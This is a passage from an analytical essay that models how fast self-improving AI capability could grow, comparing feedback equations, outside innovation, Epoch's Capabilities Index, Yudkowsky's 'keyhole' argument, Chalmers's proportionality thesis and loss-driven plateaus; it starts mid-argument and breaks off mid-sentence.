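This term peaks at C = K and then falls towards zero, so capability growth speeds up for a while and then slows back towards the outside rate, m. Both terms stay below a straight line and are never negative, so the technology neither blows up nor levels off.

The next table compares them, with a = m = 1, C₀ = 1 and K = 100.

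| Feedback term | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 100 | Years to reach 1,000 | Years to reach 10,000 | Long-run speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (no fading) | 1.7 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 8.5 | unlimited |
| C/(1 + C/100) | 1.8 | 4.8 | 16 | 107 | 101 |
| Ce^(−C/100) | 1.8 | 5.1 | 369 | 9,364 | 1 |
| none | 9 | 99 | 999 | 9,999 | 1 |

The three technologies with feedback take almost the same time to achieve the first tenfold improvement, but the fastest reaches C = 10,000 in less than a decade, while the slowest takes more than nine millennia. The spurt leaves a permanent lead of about 635 units over a technology with no feedback, but doesn't change the speed at which both continue to improve.

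Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, arrives at the straight-line outcome from Bostrom's equation, with an outside team included. If recalcitrance rises in a straight line with intelligence, perhaps because the system finds the easy improvements first, the speed becomes

dI/dt = (system's effort + team's effort) / (recalcitrance at zero + increase with intelligence)

where the system's effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. As I grows, the top and bottom of this fraction end up growing in proportion, so the speed settles at a constant. Algebraically it has the same form as m + aC/(1 + C/K).

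If the outside team is large enough, the speed starts above its limit and falls towards it, rather than approaching it from below as Benthall describes. For example, if the system's effort is I, the team's effort is 100 and recalcitrance is 1 + I, the speed falls from 100 when I is 0 to about 2 when I is 99, and keeps falling towards 1. The team's size doesn't affect that limit, because the rising difficulty makes the team less and less productive too.

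A cap on speed could also come from the time each pass through the feedback loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. If this time can't fall below some minimum and each pass adds a fixed amount of capability, growth approaches a straight line. If each pass instead adds a fixed percentage, growth approaches an exponential, and Ord finds this version quite plausible. A minimum generation time therefore makes growth linear only if the gain from each pass also stops growing.

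Feedback may fade away completely because a system can run out of things to improve in itself. Benthall argues this for prediction, which is useful for almost any other intellectual task. A system that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence can make its calculations more accurate until they are exact, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can intelligently improve its starting assumptions only by learning from data. Only better data offers improvement without a known bound, and the system has to collect it from the world.

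On this account, a system that had perfected its own algorithms would need new data and hardware to progress further. If data and hardware then raised capability at a steady rate, this would match the spurt in the table, but Benthall leaves open how hard good data will be to get.

Benthall concludes that self-modification alone is very unlikely to produce an intelligence explosion. The argument shows that limits exist but doesn't estimate how far away they are, and the size of the spurt depends on that distance. If K were a million times the starting level, capability would double about twenty times before the feedback peaked.

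## What exactly arrives at a constant rate

The m in dC/dt = m + aC^p is a fixed number of units of capability per year, however advanced the technology becomes. Outside innovation rarely arrives that way. A university might publish ten useful papers every year, but the later papers may add less capability than the early ones. A team of fifty engineers supplies a fixed amount of effort, which may achieve less and less. Outside progress in computing has tended to add a steady percentage each year, which amounts to more units every year. These cases lead to different equations, and in one of them capability can level off even though the outside supply never stops.

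### A constant supply of knowledge

In Roth's model, a system's capability depends on the research it has accumulated, R. Add a constant outside supply of knowledge, m, and the model becomes

dR/dt = m + f(R), with C = f(R)

where f is the rule that turns knowledge into capability. Knowledge grows by at least m units a year, so it passes every level in the end. Capability does the same only if f has no upper limit.

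Suppose that C = 100R/(R + 1,000), so that 1,000 units of knowledge give a capability of 50, and capability approaches 100 but never reaches it. If m = 10 and the system starts with no knowledge, capability reaches 50 after 30 years, 90 after 120 years and 99 after 958 years. By then knowledge is growing by almost 110 units a year, 10 from outside and nearly 100 from the system's own research, but capability can rise by less than 1 more. Doubling the outside supply would bring capability to 90 about 17 years sooner, but the limit would still be 100.

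The earlier proof that capability can't plateau doesn't apply here, because it relied on outside innovation adding to C directly. In this model the speed of C is

dC/dt = f′(R) × (m + C)

where f′(R) is the capability gained from one more unit of knowledge. With a bounded f, this gain falls towards zero fast enough to cancel the growth in knowledge.

Cunningham and colleagues give an example from AI in which computing power sets the ceiling. In their extreme case, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency, T is the computing power used for training, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 100, raising A from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000, and further discoveries are useless until someone builds a bigger computer. They use the example because there is evidence that algorithmic progress in AI has helped mostly at large scales. They suggest this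 could simply be because developers had little reason to look for algorithms suited to small computers while computers were growing so fast.

Test scores are bounded in the same way. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected result on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

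expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steep the curve is. On the ARC-AGI benchmark, the formula predicts a score of about 25% for a model with an ECI of 140, 72% at 150, 96% at 160 and 99% at 170. The score levels off even though the ECI rises by ten points each time, so a plateau on one benchmark is weak evidence of a plateau in capability.

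If f is a logarithm, capability grows without limit but very slowly, because each further unit of it takes about 2.7 times as much knowledge as the last. Roth's system, which had only its own research, reached a capability of about 16.6 after a million units of time. An outside supply of 100 units of knowledge per unit of time, several times what the system produces itself, would raise that to only about 18.6.

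A power law, C = R^b with b below 1, lies between these cases. When b = 1/2, the speed of C is

dC/dt = 1/2 + m/(2C)

With m = 10, outside knowledge adds 5 units of capability a year when C = 1 but only 0.05 when C = 100. In the long run, capability rises by half a unit a year, the same rate as without outside knowledge. If the system did no research and relied on outside knowledge, capability would grow only like the square root of time.

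### A fixed number of outside researchers

Instead of a fixed amount of knowledge, suppose that outsiders supply a fixed amount of work. They then face the same difficulty as the AI systems: as the technology advances, new ideas get harder for everyone to find. In Jones's equation, the research workforce now consists of N human researchers and HA AI researchers, where H is a fixed amount of computing power:

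dA/dt = δ(N + HA)^λ A^(1−β)

Ord uses the simpler version, where N is zero. If instead humans do all the research, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows like t^(1/β). If AI researchers contribute too, HA outgrows N, and when β is greater than λ, efficiency eventually grows like t^(1/(β − λ)).

Take λ = 1 and β = 1.5, so that nobody duplicates anyone else's work but ideas get harder to find quite quickly. The equation splits into a human part and an AI part:

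dA/dt = δN/√A + δH√A

The human contribution shrinks as the technology advances, while the AI contribution grows. In the next table, A starts at 1, and humans and AI each initially contribute one unit a year. The last row replaces the shrinking human contribution with the constant supply from the previous section, so it does not account for the growing difficulty.

| Source of progress | Long-run growth | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 100 | Years to reach 10,000 |
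|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | t^(2/3) | 20 | 666 | 667,000 |
| AI only | t² | 4.3 | 18 | 198 |
| Humans and AI | t² | 3.4 | 16.6 | 196 |
| AI and a constant m = 1 | t² | 2.9 | 14.6 | 190 |

The humans shorten the time to reach any level of A by at most 1.6 years. A constant m saves more time the longer growth continues, and has saved 7.8 years by the time A reaches 10,000. So if "outside innovation" means a research community of fixed size, the equation with a constant m exaggerates that community's long-run importance.

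AI labour has the larger effect. It turns growth with a falling speed into growth with a rising speed, though still slower than exponential.

### Why steady progress has needed growing effort

Jones's equation implies that when ideas for improving a technology get harder to find, the technology can improve by a steady percentage only if research effort keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that this applies to industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where raising the level of technology by 1% raises the speed of discovery by well under 1%.

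Research effort in AI has grown fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the number of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. To combine such figures, they average the growth rates of human researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, weighting each by its share of research spending. They assume that a laboratory minimises its costs, in which case an input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%.

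Suppose algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year, again with λ = 1 and β = 1.5. Research effort must then have been growing about 5.2-fold a year. If effort stayed constant from then on, efficiency would rise 1.9-fold in the next year and 6.7-fold over the next ten years, compared with 59,000-fold over ten years if the tripling continued.

A steady percentage improvement is therefore poor evidence about the return exponent, p. A loop with p = 1 produces exponential growth, but so can a much weaker loop, or no loop at all, if a company keeps hiring people and buying computers. This is why Cunningham and colleagues define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that needs no growth in outside inputs.

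### A constant percentage from outside

Often an observer doesn't know how much effort outsiders put in, only that their work improves the technology by a steady percentage. The equation is then

dC/dt = gC + aC^p

where g is the rate of growth that the outside supply would produce by itself. If C triples every year without feedback, g is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

For any p except 1, this equation turns into the savings account again. Write u for C^(1−p), and u follows

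du/dt = (1 − p)(gu + a)

When p is below 1, outside growth now acts as the interest and feedback as the regular deposits. As before, the deposits permanently raise the level of technology, but the growth rate eventually returns to g.

The size of the head start depends on s, the feedback's contribution at the start divided by the outside contribution. Capability ends up higher than it would have been without feedback by a factor of

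(1 + s)^(1/(1−p))

With s = 1, feedback doubles the speed at first. The table shows the lasting result and how many years of outside progress it equals if C would otherwise triple every year.

| p | Final level relative to outside growth alone | Worth in years |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.41 times | 0.32 |
| 0 | 2 times | 0.63 |
| 1/2 | 4 times | 1.26 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 times | 6.3 |

At p = 1/2, with C starting at 1 and a = g, capability reaches 6.1 after one year instead of 3, and 25 after two years instead of 9. After five years it is 911 instead of 243, which is already most of the fourfold advantage. The feedback term is still growing then, but it makes up only about 3% of the total speed because outside progress is growing faster. The percentage growth rate starts at twice the old trend and falls back, so someone watching it might wrongly conclude that the AI systems had stopped contributing.

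At p = 1 the growth rate stays at g + a for good. Above 1, the equation blows up after

T = ln(1 + 1/s) / ((p − 1)g)

Here the outside supply brings the blow-up much closer. Suppose p = 2 and feedback is at first only 1% as large as the outside contribution (s = 0.01). Without the outside supply, the blow-up would be 91 years away. With outside progress tripling C every year, it comes after 4.2 years, because outsiders quickly raise capability to the level where the feedback is strong. Cutting s to 0.001 delays the blow-up only to 6.3 years, and cutting it to 0.0001 only to 8.4 years.

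With p = 2, this is Moravec's equation in different units, so the early signs of the blow-up are just as faint. Two years before it, feedback adds only 12.5% to the outside contribution.

The waiting time is sensitive to p. At p = 1.1 and s = 0.01, it is 42 years rather than 4.2. Over 42 years, outside progress alone would multiply capability by about 10^20, so capability could easily reach a ceiling first.

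### A straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Whether outside progress is a constant amount or a constant percentage can depend entirely on the scale used to measure it. For example, the best-known general measure of AI capabilities has risen in a straight line.

The method behind the ECI comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,324 results to estimate a capability for each of 179 AI models and a difficulty for each of 38 benchmarks. The fit didn't use the models' release dates or the computing power used to train them, so it didn't assume any particular trend. The best models' estimated capability still rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale. The ECI uses a different scale, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly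 by about 14 points a year since OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

A linear rise in the ECI means that a model's odds of success on a benchmark grow exponentially, because each extra point multiplies those odds by a fixed factor, as in a chess rating. On ARC-AGI that factor is about 1.23, so 14 points multiply the odds nearly 19-fold. Ho and colleagues also compared their scale with the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. By their conversion, a year's gain of 0.55 units corresponds to tasks about 7.6 times as long.

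The ECI can also be related to effective compute, which is the computing power used for training (training compute) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues report that the index has risen almost in proportion to the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude, by about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). If better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. A steady rise of 14 points a year then corresponds to effective compute growing by a constant factor of about 8.6 a year.

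The conversion from points to effective computing power is rough. Epoch AI's trend for the best models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-4.5 in early 2025, was only 6 points a year, which converts to 2.5-fold annual growth in effective computing power. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four- to fivefold a year in training compute alone. The exact multiple could be quite wrong, but a straight line on a logarithmic scale still means exponential growth in the underlying quantity.

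If C is effective computing power and E is the ECI, the equation with a constant percentage from outside becomes

dE/dt = 6.5 × (g + aC^(p−1))

With p below 1, feedback makes the line steeper for a while, then the line returns to its old slope at a permanently higher level, about 9 points higher when p = 1/2 and s = 1. With p above 1, the line keeps getting steeper. While the line is straight, its slope gives only the total speed, so a slope of 14 could come from outside inputs alone or from outside inputs plus feedback with p = 1.

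### When the outside supply depends on the technology

A supply is "outside" only if it would continue at the same rate if the technology stopped improving. Some of the most important inputs to AI don't meet this condition. For example, better AI systems earn more revenue, which companies spend on more computers to train even better systems.

Modellers sometimes leave this out on purpose. For example, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds computing power fixed to study a loop that runs through software alone. But the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. They attribute the investment behind this growth to AI laboratories extrapolating scaling laws, the observed pattern that more training compute yields predictably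 better models.

Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that such a loop is already running inside individual AI companies, even though AI has had little measurable effect on the whole economy. They also point out that laboratories fund most of their spending with investors' money instead of current revenue. This weakens the link between capability and spending but doesn't remove it, since investors pay for the capability they expect. Spending can therefore far exceed revenue, or stop growing while the systems are still improving.

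Suppose AI does all the research, with λ = 1 and β = 1.5 as before, but the stock of computing power H can now grow. The amount of AI labour is HA, so algorithmic efficiency A follows dA/dt = δH√A. The last column shows what happens to A.

| New computing power bought each year | Response to 1% more AI labour | Growth of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | t² |
| A constant amount | 0% | t⁴ |
| Rises slowly with AI labour | 0.2% | t⁹ |
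| Rises faster | 0.33% | exponential |
| Rises faster still | 0.5% | blow-up |

The difficulty of finding ideas is the same in every row. Buying the same number of chips every year is enough to change the growth from t² to t⁴. If purchases respond strongly enough to AI's own work, in this example by more than 1 − λ/β, or one third, a research loop that was too weak for exponential growth blows up.

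Real economies have many more such links. In a 2026 paper, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek derived a general condition for when they add up to explosive growth. As Cunningham and colleagues present it, you first list everything that accumulates, such as algorithmic efficiency, data and the various stocks of computing power. Then you make a table, M, of how much faster each of these grows, in per cent, when there is 1% more of each of the others or of itself. Growth accelerates by itself if

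ρ(M) > 1

where ρ(M) is the table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for the strength of all the loops together. To find it, look for a mix of percentage increases that raises the speed of every stock by the same multiple of that stock's own increase. That multiple is ρ(M). In the row with a response of 0.33%, the right mix is 2% more algorithmic efficiency and 1% more computing power. These raise the two speeds by exactly 2% and 1%, so ρ(M) is 1 and growth is exponential. With a response of 0.5%, ρ(M) is about 1.2, although neither stock on its own has a strong enough effect on itself: 1% more of either raises its own speed by only 0.5%.

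Some of the loops work through economic growth rather than better algorithms. More capable AI can raise output, which pays for more training compute, which makes AI more capable. Growth also generates more training data.

Ordinary investment has a similar loop, since factories produce the income that pays for more factories. Davidson and colleagues explain that this loop doesn't explode because each additional machine adds less output when the number of workers stays the same. AI weakens this limit by letting machines do some of the workers' tasks. In their calibrated model, automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth, and automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in final goods production.

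The 13% figure depends on a generous assumption about how tasks combine, under which the tasks left to humans can't hold everything else back. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but find that automating new tasks fast enough could offset them. Even when their condition holds, a loop only slightly above the threshold might take many decades to blow up. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the loop through software. It may therefore be reasonable to treat computing power as an outside supply over a year or two, but a forecast for the next few decades has to include what pays for it.

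## The argument that self-improvement must either fizzle or explode

With outside innovation and p below 1, capability grows for ever without blowing up. One of the best-known arguments about self-improving AI concludes that this middle ground is too narrow to matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument in a series of blog posts in 2008, and the wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* collects his main statements of it. It runs roughly as follows:

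1. A roughly constant outside force can improve something smoothly. Natural selection improved brains this way, and human brains have improved technology this way.
2. When a system improves itself, its output becomes its input, so any surplus or shortfall multiplies from one round of improvement to the next.
3. Moderate growth would therefore need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.
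4. Such a law is unlikely, so self-improvement will probably either peter out or "go FOOM", Yudkowsky's term for an extremely fast takeoff.

He called the gap between the two outcomes the "soft takeoff keyhole".

### A multiplier for each improvement

The simplest model that supports this argument has a single multiplier, k. Each improvement makes one further improvement possible, k times as large. If the first has size 1 and k is below 1, the whole chain adds up to

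1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

This total is 2 when k = 0.5 and 10 when k = 0.9. When k is above 1, each improvement is larger than the last and the total grows without bound. If every round takes equally long, the growth is exponential. Ord shows that a blow-up also requires the length of the rounds to shrink rapidly towards zero.

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) uses the case k = 0.5 to argue that a system could improve itself infinitely often and still never more than double its intelligence. That limit assumes the first improvement adds 50% of the starting level. If it adds only 10%, the total gain is 20%.

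Now let outside innovation add m in every round:

next step = k × last step + m

With k below 1, the steps tend to m/(1 − k), which is 2m at k = 0.5 and 10m at k = 0.9. If m = 10 and k = 0.5, the steps are 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on towards 20. Each outside contribution starts a chain that fizzles, but new chains keep starting, so capability eventually rises at a steady speed, 1/(1 − k) times as fast as with outside innovation alone.

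| k | Total gain after 100 rounds from one improvement of size 1 | Total gain after 100 rounds with m = 1 in every round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 198 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 910 |
| 1 | 100 | 5,050 |
| 1.1 | 138,000 | 1.5 million |

Moderate growth does need a k very close to 1 in the middle column, but in the last column every k from 0 up to 1 gives growth that continues for ever. If all those values were equally likely, feedback would have a 90% chance of multiplying the outside speed by less than ten.

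In 2013 Yudkowsky illustrated k with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. There k was the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to by splitting uranium atoms. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. Each pull before the last raised k, and the neutron level climbed and then settled at a new steady value. It settled above zero because uranium also releases a few neutrons spontaneously, which gave the reactor an outside supply. The last pull raised k to 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

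In this comparison, the neutron level corresponds to the speed of improvement and capability corresponds to the total number of fissions so far, so capability keeps rising even when the neutron level settles. Growth with k above 1 can also be fairly gentle. Each doubling in the reactor took two minutes only because a small share of the neutrons arrive late. If all of them had arrived immediately, the same k would have doubled the level every tenth of a second.

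Yudkowsky also described how k could be far below 1. On many computing problems, each further gain takes exponentially more work. In that case, a system that puts work w into improving itself gets a return of log(w). Reinvesting that return raises it to log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908, and endless reinvestment raises it only to 6.915.

He himself predicted that a self-improving mind "without outside help" would either get stuck or break through into an explosion. He accepted that some minds on the border between the two would make slow, steady progress, but thought that this border "need not be wide" and that any mind on it would be moving towards the explosive side. His prediction applies only to the middle column of the table, because he limited it to minds without outside help.

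### How narrow the keyhole is

*Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* includes the unresolved puzzle of why mathematical models of self-improvement usually produce a gradual takeoff if that requires k to be in such a narrow range. Outside innovation explains part of this. The multiplier model's assumption that each improvement leads to a successor only once explains the rest.

Some improvements do work like that. A programming trick might suggest one further trick and then nothing more. But a better programming tool makes its users faster every year they use it. In the equation dC/dt = aC^p, all capability has this lasting effect, because the rate of improvement depends on the total level C and not just on the latest gain.

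Without outside innovation, a technology that starts at C = 100 and initially grows at a rate of 10 units a year has yearly gains of 10.25, 10.75, 11.25 and so on if p = 1/2. Each gain is about 1.05 times the one before, and this ratio falls towards 1. With p = −1, the gains are 9.5, 8.8 and so on, and the ratio rises from about 0.92 to 0.995 after a century. The ratio approaches 1 for every p below 1, so the system ends up in the keyhole without anyone tuning it. The p = −1 case also shows that capability can grow without limit even if each gain is smaller than the last. To guarantee a fizzle, the ratio must stay below some fixed number less than 1.

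Whether self-improvement fizzles can depend on how long each improvement lasts. In an example from *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a company with manufacturing costs of $10 million a year spends $5 million developing a process that is 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes over 16 years to pay for itself, and the essay concludes that the company can't fund an accelerating loop. That is right if the process soon becomes obsolete. But each dollar of research returns 60 cents if the process is used for ten years and $1.20 if it is used for twenty, so k could be 0.6 or 1.2. The company's later research would probably be less productive, which would lower k, but we can't tell from these figures alone whether the loop fizzles.

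The tuning premise is true of exponential growth, which requires p to be exactly 1, but not of moderate growth in general, because every p below 1 produces growth that neither stops nor blows up.

Yudkowsky could reply that growth over millions of years is, in practice, a fizzle. In one statement on the wiki page, he claims only that AI won't hit the "human timescale keyhole". He compares this to temperature, where most of the universe is far too hot or too cold for life, so a random place is unlikely to be comfortable.

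You can calculate the width of this version of the keyhole. Suppose a hundredfold rise in capability counts as moderate if it takes 10 to 100 years, and that there is again no outside innovation.

| Growth rate at the start | Values of p that give moderate growth |
|---|---|
| 10% a year | about 0.7 to 2.0 |
| 100% a year | about 0 to 0.7 |
| 1% a minute | about −2.1 to −1.6 |

The keyhole is wide for a technology that starts out improving by 10% a year, and even includes some loops that later blow up. It is narrower for one that starts out improving by 1% a minute, and requires steeply diminishing returns. The argument is therefore much stronger if self-improvement runs at computer speed from the beginning.

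When p is positive and outsiders contribute at a constant rate, however, feedback overtakes their contribution at the crossover level, where the total speed is just twice the outside speed. Feedback therefore becomes the main source of progress at close to the human pace. It could start at 1% a minute only after an abrupt change, such as a discovery that makes the feedback far stronger.

### Brakes and cascades

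Phil Goetz, a commenter on Yudkowsky's posts, called the keyhole the most important and controversial claim in the argument. He found the intuition convincing only if the whole process contains no negative feedback, meaning no effect of progress that slows further progress. He thought such a process unlikely.

If such a brake gets stronger as progress speeds up, moderate growth needs no tuning at all. Suppose that k falls as the steps get larger:

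next step = k × last step / (1 + last step/100)

The steps then settle at 50 if k = 1.5, at 100 if k = 2 and at 200 if k = 3. Any k above 1 leads to steady growth, because the steps grow until the brake has cut the effective multiplier to 1.

Yudkowsky asked for an example of such a mechanism, other than a law of diminishing returns that history had already made implausible. His own example was bureaucracy, which expands in good times and holds back economic growth. He thought an AI wouldn't have this problem, because bureaucracy comes from human stupidity and conflicting incentives. He also thought an AI would remove any brake it found.

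Goetz suggested complexity as the brake instead. As cultures become more capable, they can sustain more complexity, so their problems become more complicated. An AI couldn't remove this brake as easily as it could remove a layer of management, because the complexity comes from the capability. But Goetz didn't estimate how strong the brake is. If the 100 in the equation above were 100 million, the steps could grow about a millionfold further before the brake had the same effect.

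Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, a recent version of the objection, accepts that AI models will become central to developing their successors but predicts that friction will make progress more linear than exponential. The multiplier model gives this pattern when k is below 1 and outside innovation continues.

Yudkowsky also replied that real improvement is too uneven for smooth equations. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he describes cascades, in which one development opens the way to another. He argues that natural selection didn't speed up while human intelligence evolved, but one easy improvement led to the next, so that "walking at a constant rate, we fell up the stairs". A self-improving AI might also gain a lot of computing power at once. Every later improvement to its software would then have a larger effect, which could push k from below 1 to above 1.

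Cascades show that a smooth record is weak evidence about what comes next, since a loop can be subcritical for years and then cross the threshold. But they don't by themselves make moderate growth unlikely. For example, if k alternates between 0.5 and 1.5, a chain of improvements shrinks by a quarter every two rounds. With outside innovation of m per round, the steps alternate between 6m and 10m, so growth is uneven but its average rate is constant. To produce an explosion, the jumps have to raise k permanently, or at least for long enough to matter.

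Goetz also asked how someone who thinks the path is too irregular for quantitative prediction can know that it will miss the keyhole. Yudkowsky answered that you can estimate the size of a keyhole without knowing where an asteroid will go. This is a fair distinction, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the size of the keyhole, which he never calculated.

### Chalmers's thesis and Thorstad's objections

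Chalmers's proportionality thesis is a more precise claim about the strength of the loop. It can apply to any measurable capacity G, such as intelligence or programming ability. A system's design limit is the highest G that it could give to a system it builds. The thesis is that when G rises by some percentage, the design limit rises by at least the same percentage.

If people can build a system whose G is 10% above their own, that system can build another that is at least 10% better than itself, and so on. A hundredfold increase takes at most 49 such generations, and the thesis has to hold only until then. When the steps are measured as percentages (strictly, as changes in the logarithm of G), the multiplier k must be at least 1. In Chalmers's example of gains that halve with every generation, k is 0.5.

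Without outside innovation, G then levels off. But if outsiders raise it by a further 5% in every generation, the steps settle at about 10%, and G grows exponentially even though the thesis is false. This requires outsiders to keep raising G by the same percentage, which usually takes growing effort.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he thinks the thesis is plausible. He expects a 10% gain in the relevant capacities to bring breakthroughs worth more than 10%. His evidence is that Alan Turing, who differed fairly little from an average person, designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing important. He adds that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion.

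Thorstad objects that this example covers a single point in the history of computing, a favourable one before researchers had used up the easy ideas. A k above 1 in the 1940s is weak evidence about k many generations later. Thorstad also argues that Chalmers switches between intelligence and the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, and Turing's machines arguably had no ability to design anything. The example therefore doesn't show a single capacity amplifying itself, which the thesis requires.

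The objection about a single point is the stronger of the two. Chalmers could avoid the switch by using design ability throughout, and today's AI systems, unlike Turing's, contribute to AI design. But the thesis requires dozens of successful generations, which no single comparison between designers can establish.

Thorstad gives five more general reasons for doubt. Explosive growth is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and physical limits eventually close off routes to improvement. The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing capacity behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

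Thorstad uses drug research as an example of ideas getting harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement. But in Jones's equation, a fast-growing workforce of AI researchers can outweigh that decline.

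To show that intelligence lags behind computing capacity, Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In all five, exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in performance. For chess and Go, the linear result depends on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. The other three don't use Elo ratings, so that objection doesn't apply to them. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. They would also have to show that it tracks the ability to design better systems.

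Most of these objections are to sustained exponential or faster growth. They give much less reason to doubt that a loop with k below 1 could multiply the speed of outside innovation several times over.

### Low apples and high apples

The multiplier can also change as a technology advances, because some stretches of progress offer more easy improvements than others. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI research to picking apples from a tree. Humans can reach the whole tree but pick slowly. AI agents are like cheap robots that pick quickly but can't reach above a certain height. If a share z of the apples is within the robots' reach, then

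apples left = z × e^(−H−R) + (1 − z) × e^(−H)

where H and R measure how much searching the humans and robots have done.

Suppose that z is 0.4 and humans have already picked half the apples at every height. The robots can pick only another 20% of the original crop, however long they search. After that, humans keep picking the same fraction of the remaining apples per unit of effort as before. Each new generation of agents therefore causes a one-time jump in progress, whereas in most other models better AI permanently speeds up research.

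Cunningham and Shetty find signs of this pattern in work up to March 2026. In one experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by about 11%. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, a new optimisation method invented by humans cut the time by 21%, while two patches that AI systems helped to write saved only about 1% each. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents could advance a well-studied problem by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work, but that running an agent twice would not double the gain.

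To turn this into a model of self-improvement, they let the robots grow taller as the total harvest increases. If the robots work alone, the multiplier is

k = apples per metre of height × metres of growth per apple

Suppose each apple adds 20 centimetres to a robot's reach. With three apples per metre, k is 0.6, and an extra metre of reach leads to a total gain of 2.5 metres before growth stops. With six apples per metre, k is 1.2 and growth sustains itself, at least until the robots reach a sparser part of the tree. Cunningham and Shetty describe this version as only a proof of concept, and it leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments.

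Cunningham and Shetty also state the condition in terms of the length of tasks that agents can complete. Growth is explosive if each doubling of that length improves the next generation by more than one doubling. This is close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, with task length as the capacity G. The difference is that Cunningham and Shetty expect the answer to depend on how many easy discoveries remain at each height. A measurement at one height therefore doesn't settle what happens further up, which was Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example.

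Human researchers also pick apples, which helps the robots grow but leaves fewer for them to find. If humans have already picked half of the apples just above the robots' reach, a k of 1.2 falls to 0.6. The human contribution also dwindles in this model, because the tree has a fixed number of apples within human reach. Cunningham and Shetty point out that in reality human discoveries can also create new openings for agents, as if new apples grew on the lower branches.

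Even without new apples, humans can turn a fizzle into an explosion. Robots working alone may stop at a sparse stretch of the tree, although the branches above it are full. Humans can pick apples from those higher branches, and the extra growth may carry the robots past the sparse stretch.

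## What makes capability level off: losses, ceilings and bottlenecks

The proof that constant outside innovation rules out a plateau assumes that a technology keeps everything it gains. But machines wear out, experts retire and old methods stop working. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, suspect that AI algorithms lose value too, because an algorithm that works well in a small model such as GPT-2 might work badly in the much larger GPT-4.

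### Losses that grow with capability

Suppose that a fixed fraction d of capability disappears each year, or that upkeep takes effort in proportion to the level of the technology. The equation becomes

dC/dt = m + aC^p − d × C

If p is below 1, losses eventually catch up with gains, because doubling capability doubles the losses but less than doubles the feedback. With a = m = 1, p = 1/2 and d = 0.1, feedback and losses are both 10 units a year at C = 100, so capability would stop there without outside innovation. An outside supply of 1 unit a year raises it to 119, where losses of 11.9 units match 10.9 from feedback and 1 from outside. Starting from C = 1, capability takes 41 years to reach 100, compared with less than 15 years without losses. After that, the gap to 119 halves about every 13 years.

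More outside innovation raises this plateau but can't remove it. With m = 10, for example, capability levels off at 262.

The plateau may be very high, though. Without an outside supply, it is (a/d)^(1/(1−p)), which is 100 here. Cutting the loss rate from 10% to 1% a year raises it to 10,000. Keeping the loss rate at 10% but increasing p to 0.9 raises it to ten billion.

At p = 1, losses reduce the compounding rate from a to a − d. If a is larger than d, growth is still exponential. If they are equal, capability rises by m a year indefinitely. If d is larger, capability levels off at m/(d − a), so doubling the outside supply m doubles the plateau.

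### A tipping point

With p above 1, small differences in the outside supply can decide between a plateau and a blow-up. For p = 2, gains equal losses at two levels of capability:

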